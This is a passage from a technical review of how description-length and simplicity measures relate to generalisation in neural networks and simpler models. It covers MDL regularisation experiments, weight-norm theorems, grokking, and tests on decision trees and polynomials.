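| Data bits + L2 | 0.375 | infinite | 6 | 33 |
| Data bits + network bits (MDL) | 0.381 | 0.258 | 1 | 7 |

An error is infinite when a network assigns zero probability to a symbol that then occurs. The MDL network has the highest training error of the four that use the data, and its test error is the lowest possible. The test error is below the training error because long strings contain more predictable symbols. This is a clear case of a complexity penalty preventing overfitting, but the MDL network also has far fewer units and connections, so the result could come from its small size rather than its simple weights.

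### Starting from a perfect network

A search can fail because its objective is wrong or because it never finds the best network. To tell these causes apart, Abudy, Well and colleagues (*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, 2025) started from "golden" networks that already solved each task perfectly. With a good objective, training should keep the golden network or find one at least as good.

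Abudy and colleagues used six languages: aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Dyck-1 (balanced parentheses), Dyck-2 (balanced parentheses and square brackets), nested addition formulas such as ((1+1)+1), and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". The test sets contained every string up to a certain length, weighted by its true probability, so they could compute the lowest possible test error. They report the percentage by which each network's error exceeded it.

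In the first experiment, the genetic algorithm could change both the structure and the weights. Without a penalty, the networks could grow to at most three times the golden network's code length.

| Task | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
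| Addition formulas | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| English fragment | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

MDL was best on every task. On aⁿbⁿ, the L2 network had much smaller weights than the MDL network, with a sum of squares of 2.9 against 15, but its code was longer, at 600 bits against 139.

The second experiment kept the structure fixed and changed only the weights and biases, which makes it the better test of simple parameters.

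| Task | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| Addition formulas | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 21.3 |
| English fragment | 0.8 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |

MDL's advantage almost disappears on the two simplest languages. Much of its lead on them in the first experiment seems to have come from limiting the network's structure, which L1 and L2 do only indirectly. MDL still leads on the three most complex languages, so simple weights appear to help even when the number of units can't change.

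The size of the lead is less certain. Many of the L1 and L2 networks gave zero probability to a possible symbol, so their test error was infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced these zeros with 10⁻¹⁰, so each such symbol adds about 33 bits to the error. With 10⁻⁵, each would add about 17 bits, and the affected percentages would be much lower. They also list only one random seed, so we don't know how much the results vary between runs.

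MDL didn't always keep the perfect network either. When it could change the network's structure for Dyck-2, it cut the network's code from 579 bits to 327 and added only 9 bits to the encoded training data. This reduced the total description length, but the test error rose by 2%. For the English fragment, it cut the code from 870 bits to 414, but the shorter network gave zero probability to a word that can occur. We should expect MDL to keep the golden networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1, because earlier MDL searches had found them.

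### Why standard penalties move the weights

In a third experiment, Abudy and colleagues trained three of the golden networks by gradient descent. They couldn't include MDL, because its code length has no useful gradient. *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, gives the full results. As before, the errors are percentages above the minimum.

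| Task | Golden network | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

Every form of training made the golden networks worse, and the standard penalties did more damage than having no penalty.

The line fitted to ten points shows why. Least squares moves the slope away from its true value to fit the noise, and ridge regression pulls it below that value, while the two-part code keeps the true value. In general, the L2 penalty falls when a nonzero weight moves towards zero. A perfect network whose weights have to keep their values therefore can't be a minimum of the training objective, though with a small λ the nearest minimum may be very close.

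The size of the drift depends on λ, and for gradient descent Abudy and colleagues used only λ = 1. The weights also moved only a short distance during the runs. On aⁿbⁿ, L2 lowered the sum of squared weights only from 719 to 708. So the experiment shows which way the penalties push the weights, but not how well a tuned penalty would perform.

Without a penalty, the code for the weights grew from 274 to 5,524 bits on aⁿbⁿ and from 599 to 20,043 bits on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, while the test error rose by only 0.1 percentage points in each case. A parameter string can become 20 or 30 times longer with almost no effect on predictions. A code based on noise or flatness would use few bits for most of the added digits.

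Abudy and colleagues object more generally to L1 and L2 because small weights can still store information in their digits. In the thesis, Abudy imagines a network that encodes all of *War and Peace* after the decimal point of a single weight. The weight is less than 1, so both penalties are small, but the weight's code is as long as the book. If precision is limited, a network could spread the text over many weights instead.

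This proves that small weights don't guarantee simplicity when precision is unlimited. It doesn't show that training produces such weights, and the network would also need a way to read the digits. Adding noise to the weights would also expose this kind of memorisation, since changing the later digits would destroy the text.

### Weight norm and Kolmogorov complexity

A theorem seems to contradict this objection. Musat (2026) proved in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that, for certain networks, the size of the smallest weights that can compute a function measures the function's Kolmogorov complexity.

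The theorem is about looped transformers. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and a looped one applies the same layer again and again. Its working memory grows by one position at each step, which allows it to simulate any Turing machine. Every weight has to be a multiple of a fixed number δ, up to a fixed maximum. For any p ≥ 1, let N(f) be the smallest possible sum of |w|ᵖ over all such networks that compute the function f. (For L1, p is 1, and for L2, it is 2.) Then

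N(f)/δᵖ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) goes to infinity.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks:

1. A nonzero weight is at least δ in size, so a network with a sum of S has at most S/δᵖ nonzero weights. Call this limit m. To describe the network, we list the positions and values of these weights. Each position takes about log₂ m bits and the values take few, so the program has about m log₂ m bits. A small norm therefore guarantees a short program.
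2. In the other direction, a network can store a program in the pattern of zero and nonzero entries of a large matrix. There are so many possible patterns that n bits need only about n/log₂ n nonzero entries, all of size δ. A small circuit reads the pattern, and the rest of the network runs the program.

A program of a million bits would need about 50,000 nonzero weights by this formula, each contributing about 20 bits through its position.

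For weight decay to act like a complexity penalty, λ has to convert the norm into bits. Musat shows that λ should be about log₂ C / δᵖ, where C is the length of the best two-part code for the training data. If C is a million bits, each weight of the smallest nonzero size, δ, then adds 20 bits to the penalty. With this λ, the network with the lowest penalised error gives a two-part code whose length, divided by C, approaches 1 as the tasks become more complex. Nobody can compute C, but a guess that is wrong by a constant factor leads to the same limit.

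Both results can be true because they make different assumptions about the weights. The *War and Peace* example needs a weight with very many digits, but a weight in Musat's networks can take only a fixed number of values. Such a network can store more information only by using more nonzero weights, and each of these adds to the norm. In Abudy and colleagues' networks, weights are fractions of any precision, so a weight can be tiny and still have a long description.

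The theorem also applies only in the limit of very complex functions. For a 1,000-bit program, the matrix in Musat's construction would have 11 × 11 = 121 cells, which can't store 1,000 bits. All the golden networks have codes shorter than 1,000 bits. Even for a million-bit program, the construction as written uses about 375,000 nonzero entries, over seven times as many as the formula gives.

Finally, the theorem describes the network with the lowest possible penalised error, which training may never find. Abudy and colleagues studied the networks that training actually produced, with penalties not calibrated in Musat's way. Musat acknowledges that the results leave out training dynamics, and also found that small norms are not typical of random networks. As looped networks with independent random weights get larger, either almost none of them have a small norm or almost all of them never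 produce any output.

The theorem therefore gives a reason why weight decay could favour simple functions in very large, low-precision networks. It doesn't show that weight decay does so in ordinary training. One could test this by repeating the golden-network experiments with weights on a fixed grid and a calibrated λ.

### The difficulty of finding short codes

Gradient descent needs an objective that changes smoothly, but description length can jump between nearly equal weights. In the fraction code, 1/2 takes 7 bits and 501/1,000 takes about 41. Lan and colleagues therefore needed a genetic algorithm, and it didn't always succeed. For Dyck-2, the best network it found had a total description length of 148,497 bits, while a correct network they had designed by hand had only 147,804. Each of Abudy and colleagues' genetic searches occupied 252 processor cores for up to two days, while their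 gradient-descent runs finished within an hour on a personal computer.

The alternative is to replace the code length with a smooth quantity, as Hinton and van Camp did using noise. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a replacement can still reward every kind of regularity that a program could express. They call a family of codes asymptotically optimal if, under the same limits on time and memory, its shortest two-part code is at most a constant longer than the best program-based one. As these limits grow, the code approaches the ideal one based on K.

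They proved that codes of this kind exist for transformers. In their construction, most of the weights act as a fixed interpreter that simulates a Turing machine, and a series of extra trainable inputs contains the program. More layers give the program more time, and more inputs give it more memory. With a suitable prior, the network's code is then only a constant longer than the program, however large the network is.

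This first code is no easier to minimise than K, so Shaw and colleagues constructed a smooth version, in which every weight is noisy and the prior is a mixture of normal distributions. Groups of weights share a prior, which training adjusts. Weights take few bits if they cluster around a few common values, and a weight that has no effect can follow the prior and take no bits. Shaw and colleagues proved that this version is also asymptotically optimal.

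They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Standard transformers usually fail on strings longer than those in training. They also built a solution by hand, using a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights.

| Starting weights | Objective | Network bits | Data bits | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
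| Random | Data bits only | – | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Smooth description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Smooth description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The objective correctly favoured the hand-built network, which generalises and has a description over 3,000 times shorter than the trained network's. But training from random weights did not find a solution with a description nearly that short, and the resulting network was only slightly better than guessing on longer strings. In a simpler network, Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure to the prior. Its separate peaks had merged into one, so it no longer favoured weights clustered around a few values.

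As with the golden networks, this experiment shows that a known solution scores well, but not that a training method can find it. Shaw and colleagues say that earlier methods for training compressible networks had not yet led directly to MDL-based regularisers that reliably improve generalisation, and their own runs don't provide one either.

### Measurements on larger models

Recent work on larger networks measures description length without using it as a penalty. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extended MDL to networks in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. They multiply log₂ n by a "learning coefficient" instead of by half the number of parameters, as classical MDL does. This coefficient is smaller when the weights can change in some directions without affecting the outputs. For example, the model y = (a + b)x has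 two parameters, but only their sum matters, so it needs ½ log₂ n bits rather than log₂ n. This generalises the argument about flat minima.

They estimated the coefficient for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress without increasing the loss. When they compressed the models by reducing the precision of the weights, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This supports the coefficient as a measure of code length, but they did not compare it with the generalisation gap.

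In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared description length with generalisation using prequential regret, which is computed from the course of training alone. They proved that, for networks that fit the training data almost exactly, the expected value of this regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation between prequential regret and generalisation error was above 0.9.

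The code in this result gives short descriptions to weights that the training algorithm is likely to produce. Such weights can have long, irregular strings of digits, so the correlation is not evidence for algorithmically simple parameters in particular. The correlation also doesn't show whether a penalty that lowered the regret would lower the error.

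## Does ordinary training already lead to simple parameters?

Most people train neural networks without a description-length penalty. They lower the training error by gradient descent, perhaps with some weight decay, and the networks often generalise anyway. One proposed explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency of training to reach simple solutions without an explicit reward for simplicity. There is good evidence that small networks are biased towards simple functions, but the evidence that training leads to simple weights is much weaker. In one well-studied case, networks trained only for low error kept complex weights and never generalised.

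### Random weights, simple functions

A simple example is a single unit that multiplies two inputs, each 0 or 1, by weights, adds a bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If we draw the weights and the bias from a standard normal distribution, the unit gives the same output for every input about 55% of the time. Only two of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs are constant, but many settings of the weights and bias produce them. For example, a strongly negative bias gives 0 for every input unless the weights are large enough to offset it.

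In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied the same effect in a larger network, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The network could fit all 1,000 functions that they picked at random, so it can probably express almost any of the 2¹²⁸.

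They then drew 100 million random settings of the weights. If every function were equally likely, none should have appeared twice. Instead, some appeared many orders of magnitude more often than this baseline predicts, and the frequent ones had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Other complexity measures, including the length of the shortest Boolean formula, showed the same pattern.

The explanation is a weaker relative of the coding theorem, with random weights in place of random programs. A network isn't a universal computer, so the theorem itself does not apply. But for maps that have a short description themselves, earlier work had argued for the limit

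P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights give the function f, K̃(f) is its estimated complexity, and a and b don't depend on f. For this network, Valle-Pérez and colleagues fitted a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0, so ten more units of complexity lower the limit about 14-fold. They concede that the limit is not fully rigorous for short strings. More recently, Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, proved a related result for one kind of layered machine. Adding layers drives the distribution of its outputs towards algorithmic probability, before the outputs collapse onto the constants true and false.

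None of this makes the weights simple. At 32 bits each, the network's 2,001 random weights and biases take about 64,000 bits to store, while the function they compute takes at most 128 bits to describe.

To see whether the bias helps with learning, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the rest. Any such training set is consistent with 2⁶⁴ functions, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other inputs. The trained network did much better than chance when the target function was simple. For a given simple target, runs that found simpler functions also tended to make fewer errors. The advantage over chance disappeared when the target's complexity was close to the maximum.

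Some researchers describe the same facts in terms of volume, saying solutions that generalise fill a large part of weight space. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that this is best seen as a consequence of simplicity bias. A simple target occupies a relatively large share of weight space, so even random guessing might find it in a few tries.

### Weakening the bias

These results left open whether some other property of networks was responsible for the good generalisation, because there was no way to weaken the bias towards simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) provided one, using networks with ten layers of 40 units and the tanh activation function, which squashes each unit's output to between −1 and 1. When the initial weights have a large standard deviation, such networks enter a chaotic regime, in which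 small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The bias then becomes weaker.

In one experiment, networks with initial weight standard deviations of 1 (ordinary) and 8 (chaotic) were trained from 1,000 random initialisations until they fitted 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly. On simple targets, the chaotic networks made significantly more errors on the other 64 inputs. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the ordinary networks most often learned simpler ones. On very complex targets, both did badly.

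The chaotic networks were still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This was not enough to offset how many more complex functions there are, since the number with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the total probability of all functions with complexity K is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). When α is 1, random weights are as likely to give a function of complexity 120 as one of complexity 20. When α is 0.9, complexity 120 is about 1,000 times as likely, so a slightly weaker bias can mean that random weights give almost only complex functions.

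For the ordinary networks, the measured distribution over complexity was nearly flat. According to the journal abstract, the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions. The 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, said only that the bias was "strong enough to counteract" this growth, which seems closer to the measured result.

Changing the initial weights also changes how sensitive a network is to its inputs and perhaps how easy it is to train, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity. Another experiment comes closer to isolating it. It used 100 training inputs and discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded a set limit. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners typically could not fit the training data. The error was lowest when the limit matched the target's complexity. As the limit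 rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew linearly, but the ordinary networks' error hardly changed.

So an explicit limit on the complexity of the function prevents overfitting in a learner with no bias of its own, but helps little in a network that already has a strong bias. This might help explain why common regularisers often make only a small difference to standard networks.

Gradient descent does not seem to be the main source of the bias toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be by multiplying the probability that random weights give a function of complexity K by the probability (1 − ε)ᵐ that a function with error rate ε fits m training examples. They took ε from the most accurate functions they knew of at each complexity. The predictions captured the main trends for three targets and several sizes of training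 set, even though the calculation included no information about gradient descent. The researchers accept that gradient descent may add useful biases of its own, particularly in large models.

Similar patterns appeared on images, in fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Larger initial weights led to more complex functions at initialisation and to higher test error. The difference between the networks shrank when 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels were corrupted. But these systems are too large for the full calculation, so the evidence here rests on an analogy with the small networks.

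### Measuring the weights

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) proposes measuring simplicity only in the function a network computes. It approximates the network with polynomials and penalises the high-degree parts. One reason for this approach is that the weights are partly arbitrary. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive totals and replace negative ones with zero, we can multiply all the weights into a unit by 1.7 and divide all the weights out of it by the same number. This changes the digits of the weights without changing the function.

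The hypothesis about simple parameters concerns the digits of the weights, so we need to measure the weights themselves. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues randomly selected 200 pretrained image models from the TIMM collection, each with up to 100 million parameters, and compared their weights with the weights at initialisation. They measured complexity with BDM, which adds up CTM values for small blocks. They conclude that training makes weights algorithmically simpler.

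This effect can be small, as it was in their own training runs on CIFAR-10. They trained each network three times and computed BDM on the weights after reducing them to binary values.

| Network | Test accuracy | BDM after training, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, five hidden layers | 56.4% | 0.96 |
| ResNet20 | 92.2% | 0.90 |
| Tiny-ViT | 86.6% | 1.00 |

The ratio of 1.00 is hard to interpret because, as Bakhtiarifard and colleagues acknowledge, BDM is uninformative for large models. All three networks were also trained with weight decay, so even the 4% and 10% reductions may not come from training for low error alone.

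The same researchers tested the effect of forcing weights to be simpler. Their method, Mosaic-of-Motifs, divides the weights into small blocks and, after each training step, replaces every block with the nearest of a limited set of shared blocks. For Tiny-ViT, one setting made the guaranteed description about three times shorter and gave an accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 86.6% without the restriction. For ResNet20, a setting that cut BDM by 93% lowered accuracy to 66.2%. Networks can evidently tolerate a good deal of repetition in their weights, but these results don't clearly show that repetition improves predictions.

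### Networks with one-bit weights

*Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) studies small networks in which every weight has one of two values, because BDM works best on small binary objects. It covers 50 combinations of dataset and architecture, with 200 training runs for most of them. In the MNIST runs, each network trained on a different random selection of 25,000 digits, reduced to 10 × 10 pixels.

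They cut the weight matrices into 4 × 4 blocks and computed BDM and entropy throughout training. They then calculated each measure's Pearson correlation with the training loss, leaving out the last epochs, where overfitting might begin. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals.

| Data | Hidden units | Entropy and loss | BDM and loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8, 4 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.77–0.86 | 52.1% |
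| MNIST | 32, 16 | 0.74–0.79 | 0.92–0.94 | 79.5% |
| MNIST | 128, 64 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.92–0.93 | 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 32, 16 | 0.03–0.17 | 0.30–0.46 | 73.1% |
| Synthetic waves | 64, 32 | 0.36–0.45 | 0.71–0.77 | 96.5% |
| Phone motion sensors | 8, 4 | 0.68–0.77 | 0.63–0.74 | 73.7% |
| MNIST, shuffled labels | 32, 16 | 0.60–0.66 | 0.65–0.71 | – |
| Random images and labels | 32, 16 | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.79 | – |

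On MNIST, the loss and BDM fell together. Sakabe and colleagues take this as support for the view that learning is a form of algorithmic compression. They emphasise that BDM followed the loss more closely than entropy did on the digits, clothing and waves, and that this advantage disappeared in the two controls, where there was nothing to learn.

BDM and the loss were also strongly correlated in the controls, which is more important for overfitting. A network that memorises random labels can't generalise, yet its weights became simpler by this measure as its training loss fell. The correlation was much higher on random data (0.74–0.79) than on Fashion-MNIST (0.30–0.46), where the network learned something useful. BDM's advantage over entropy is not a dependable sign of learning either, since it was absent on the motion-sensor data.

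The correlation also calls for caution because training loss falls almost by design, so anything else that falls steadily will correlate with it. It doesn't measure how much complexity fell either, since a value of 0.93 is compatible with a drop of 1% or 50%. The study did not test whether networks with simpler weights had smaller generalisation gaps.

### Complexity during grokking

In grokking, a network first fits its training data perfectly while failing on new examples, then, after much more training, suddenly starts getting them right. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) used this delay to see when the weights become simple.

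The experiments used small transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after division by 113. Each of the four operations has 12,769 possible questions. The training set contained 20% of these for addition and multiplication, and 30% for subtraction and division.

Directly compressing the trained weights shows almost nothing about how simple they are, because most of the file is noise left over from the random initialisation and the random order of the training examples. DeMoss and colleagues remove this noise as follows.

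1. Replace each weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only its strongest components. A matrix of 128 × 512 has 65,536 entries, but ten components need only about 6,400 numbers.
2. Round the remaining numbers to a grid.
3. Check that the training loss has changed by less than a fixed tolerance. If so, compress the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor.
4. Repeat with other ranks and grid spacings, and keep the smallest file.

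The resulting files are 30 to 40 times smaller than without the first two steps. But their size measures the complexity of a simpler network that performs about as well on the training data. The original weights may be much more complex.

With regularisation, the networks' complexity rose while they memorised the training examples, peaked, and then fell as they began to generalise. Without it, complexity rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalised. On these tasks, training only for low error did not lead to simple weights.

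This seems to conflict with the networks with one-bit weights, whose complexity fell even as they memorised random labels. The likely reason is that the two studies count the initial randomness differently. BDM counts it in full, so complexity starts near its maximum and has little room to rise. In the grokking study, an untrained network performs no better than guessing, so almost all the detail in its weights can be removed with little effect on the loss. Its complexity therefore starts low and rises as the network memorises examples. The grokking study's approach is better suited to questions about overfitting, but its results depend on which steps are used to simplify the weights. When DeMoss and colleagues used only rounding, without the low-rank step, they no longer saw complexity rise and fall for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay.

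They also designed a regulariser based on spectral entropy. Any matrix has a list of singular values, which give the strengths of its components. Dividing these by their sum gives shares σ̄ᵢ that add up to 1, and the spectral entropy is

H = −Σ σ̄ᵢ ln σ̄ᵢ

The exponential of H is called the effective rank. Four equal components have an effective rank of 4. If one of the four has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. H changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can minimise it, unlike a compressed file size.

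Networks trained with this regulariser generalised and had the lowest effective rank and the smallest files of all the networks tested. Networks trained with weight decay alone also generalised but remained more complex. The regulariser combined the spectral-entropy penalty with weight decay and noise added to the weights, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed. The regulariser rewards low rank and low precision, neither of which requires a pattern in the weights' remaining digits.

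DeMoss and colleagues report that none of their networks fitted into a small enough file to give a meaningful bound, though those trained with the new regulariser came closest. For addition, with about 2,550 training examples, the Occam bound would limit the gap to less than 1 only if the whole network fitted into about 920 bytes.

### Predicting the gap from the course of training

The grokking experiments compare a few kinds of training on closely related tasks. Yang and colleagues tested their measure, prequential regret, across hundreds of networks. The measure is based on an imagined sender who transmits the training labels to a receiver who already has the images and can run the same training program.

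1. Divide the training data into blocks of increasing size (up to 40 in their experiments).
2. Encode the labels of the first block by assuming that every class is equally likely. With ten classes, this takes 3.32 bits per image.
3. Train the network on the blocks sent so far, and use its predictions to encode the labels of the next block. The better the predictions, the fewer the bits. Repeat until all the blocks have been sent.
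4. Train the network on all the data, and count the bits it would need for all the training labels.
5. Subtract this number from the total in steps 2 and 3. The difference is the regret.

Suppose there are three blocks of 100, 900 and 14,000 images. The labels in the first block take 332 bits in total, those in the second take 2.5 bits each, and those in the third take 1 bit each, which adds up to 332 + 2,250 + 14,000 = 16,582 bits. If the final network can encode all 15,000 labels at 0.1 bits each, or 1,500 bits, the regret is 15,082 bits, or about 1 bit per image.

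Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, combining three depths, three levels of weight decay, three batch sizes, four random seeds and five subsets of 15,000 images. Among the networks with a training accuracy above 85%, the Pearson correlation between regret and the generalisation gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification errors. An earlier estimate of the information that the weights contain about the training data had correlations of 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for errors. The best competing measure, which also uses the network's internal activations, reached 0.84 and 0.72.

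Of the 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, three had negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on the length of any description. All three were trained with strong weight decay and had a training accuracy below 25%, so the theory, which requires a nearly exact fit, doesn't apply to them.

There is a reason to expect these strong correlations that has nothing to do with simplicity. The network that encodes each block has not trained on it, so the bits in step 3 measure the network's loss on unseen images. With 40 blocks, a network trained on the first 88% of the images encodes the last 12%. The regret per image is therefore the average loss on unseen images during training, minus the final training loss. The generalisation gap, measured in loss, is the final network's loss on unseen images, minus the same final training loss. The two quantities share a term, and their other terms measure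 nearly the same thing at different stages of training.

Prequential regret is still useful because it predicts the gap without a separate validation set. But we could expect it to do so even if the complexity of the weights did not affect generalisation.

### Correlation and cause

Two networks that compute the same function have the same generalisation gap, even if their weights differ. Simple weights can therefore improve predictions only by changing which function training finds. A penalty on complex weights could do this by making functions that need such weights harder to reach.

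If simple weights and small gaps occur together, it may be partly because generalising makes the weights simpler. A network that has learned a general rule no longer has to store individual examples. This would fit the grokking results, where complexity fell as generalisation set in. Or a third factor may produce both. Weight decay, for example, can reduce the information in the weights and change which function the network learns, and it was one of the settings that varied among the CIFAR networks.

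Experiments that deliberately change complexity provide stronger evidence. Mingard and colleagues did this for functions with their upper limit. DeMoss and colleagues came closest to doing it for weights, but their regulariser changed the weights' size, precision and rank together. A more direct test would compare two penalties that lead to the same precision and effective rank, only one of which also rewards patterns in the weights. Smaller generalisation gaps in the networks with patterned weights would be evidence for algorithmic simplicity in particular.

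## Does the effect hold for polynomials, decision trees and symbolic formulas?

Some model classes are small enough that researchers can build every model that fits the data and check whether the simple ones predict better, which is infeasible for neural networks. The results differ by model class. Limiting the number of coefficients protects polynomials from overfitting, but the smallest decision trees are often not the most accurate. For symbolic formulas and theories of human choice, the main results are not about error on new data. Almost all of these studies measure simplicity by a model's number of parts or its flexibility, and very few reward parameters with simple digits.

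### Polynomials and the number of coefficients

For a polynomial, Rissanen's criterion adds a penalty of ½ log₂ n bits per coefficient, where n is the number of data points. Nannen compares it with the Akaike information criterion (AIC) of 1973, which adds 1.44 bits per coefficient regardless of n.

For the ten points from y = 0.5x plus noise, the ninth-degree polynomial scores worse than the least-squares slope under both Rissanen's criterion and AIC. Its perfect fit saves 6.5 bits on the residuals, but its nine extra coefficients add 15 bits under Rissanen's criterion and 13 under AIC.

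This calculation assumes we know how noisy the data are. If we estimate the noise from the residuals, the estimate for a curve through every point is zero, and the curve's score improves without limit under both criteria. Nannen reports that Rissanen's criterion could compete with AIC at reducing error on new data, but did rather poorly on small samples, where protection against overfitting is most needed.

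He also argues that the best polynomial for prediction need not have the same degree as the one that produced the data. In his example, a polynomial of degree 4 produced 100 training points with a noise variance of 1. On 3,000 new points, the fitted polynomial of degree 4 had an error of 3.4, compared with 1.04 for the one of degree 8.

The figure of 3.4 is suspiciously high, because a least-squares fit with the five correct coefficients should have an error of only about 1.05 on such data. Nannen rules out inaccurate algorithms as the cause, but noise alone can't explain the difference. This example is therefore weak evidence against choosing the simpler polynomial.

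### The structure function and loss–complexity curves

Instead of picking one model, we can ask how good the best fit is at every level of complexity. The Kolmogorov structure function does this for a string x:

h_x(α) = min { log₂ |S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α }

The model here is a set S of strings that includes x. We may use up to α bits to describe S, and then need log₂ |S| bits to pick out x from its members.

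Suppose x has 1,000 bits, of which 100 are ones in irregular positions. The set of all strings of this length is easy to describe, but picking out x from it takes 1,000 bits. Adding the number of ones to the set's description takes about ten more bits and reduces the bits needed to pick out x to 464. After that, each bit added to the description reduces this number by only about one, because the positions of the ones have no pattern. The curve therefore falls steeply and then bends, and a model beyond the bend describes accidental details of the data.

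K(S) cannot be computed, so *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (Kolpakov, 2026) replaces it with a computable measure, such as the number of coefficients, and replaces log₂ |S| with the training error. The resulting curve gives the lowest training error for each limit on complexity.

Kolpakov presents a limit on complexity as equivalent to a penalty of λ times the complexity. The two are equivalent only if the curve of error against complexity is convex, meaning that each further unit of complexity reduces the error by no more than the one before. Suppose three models have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 and errors of 10, 9 and 0. A limit of 2 selects the middle model, but no penalty does, because the middle model beats the simplest only if λ is below 1 and the most complex only if λ is above 9. A search that stops at a complexity limit can therefore return models that a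 complexity penalty never selects.

In one experiment, Kolpakov fitted polynomials to noisy values of sin(6πx) for x between 0 and 1. The curve had bends at degrees 7 and 9, whether the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.3. The error measured against sin(6πx) itself kept falling as the degree rose. He concludes that linear models, which include polynomials, are relatively robust to overfitting. This can't be true in general, because the ten-point example and Nannen's larger experiment both show severe overfitting once a polynomial has enough coefficients.

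### Decision trees that fit equally well

A decision tree classifies an example by running a series of tests on its features. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the class. A tree with more tests has a longer description.

Murphy and Pazzani (*Exploring the Decision Forest*, 1994) used a massively parallel computer to build every decision tree that perfectly classified a small training set. These trees all had the same training error, so they could see how accuracy on new examples varied with tree size alone.

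In the main task, examples had five yes-or-no features: A, B, X, Y and Z. An example was positive if X, Y and Z were all true, or if A and B were both true. In each of 100 trials, Murphy and Pazzani trained on 20 of the 32 possible examples and tested on the other 12. The smallest correct tree has eight tests.

Trees with five tests were more accurate on average than trees with four, and trees with seven were more accurate than trees with six. From seven to 16 tests, accuracy fell steadily. Very large trees were also less likely to get every new example right. About 4.7% of the trees with eight tests did so, compared with 1.3% of those with 13.

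In a further 1,000 trials, they compared the smallest trees with larger ones from the same trial. When the smallest tree had six tests, a randomly chosen tree with eight tests was more accurate 56% of the time and less accurate 23% of the time. When the smallest tree had five tests, it was usually the better choice. Across all trials, always choosing the smallest tree was still better than always choosing a tree larger by a fixed number of tests. But a learner that took the size of the smallest tree into account would have chosen a larger tree in 599 of the 1,000 trials.

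The target's complexity explains much of this. If the smallest correct tree has eight tests, any smaller tree must misclassify some cases. For simpler targets, such as "A is true" or "A and B are true", the smallest trees were the most accurate. In a 1995 follow-up, Murphy found that preferring small trees helped when the target was simple and preferring large trees helped when it was complex.

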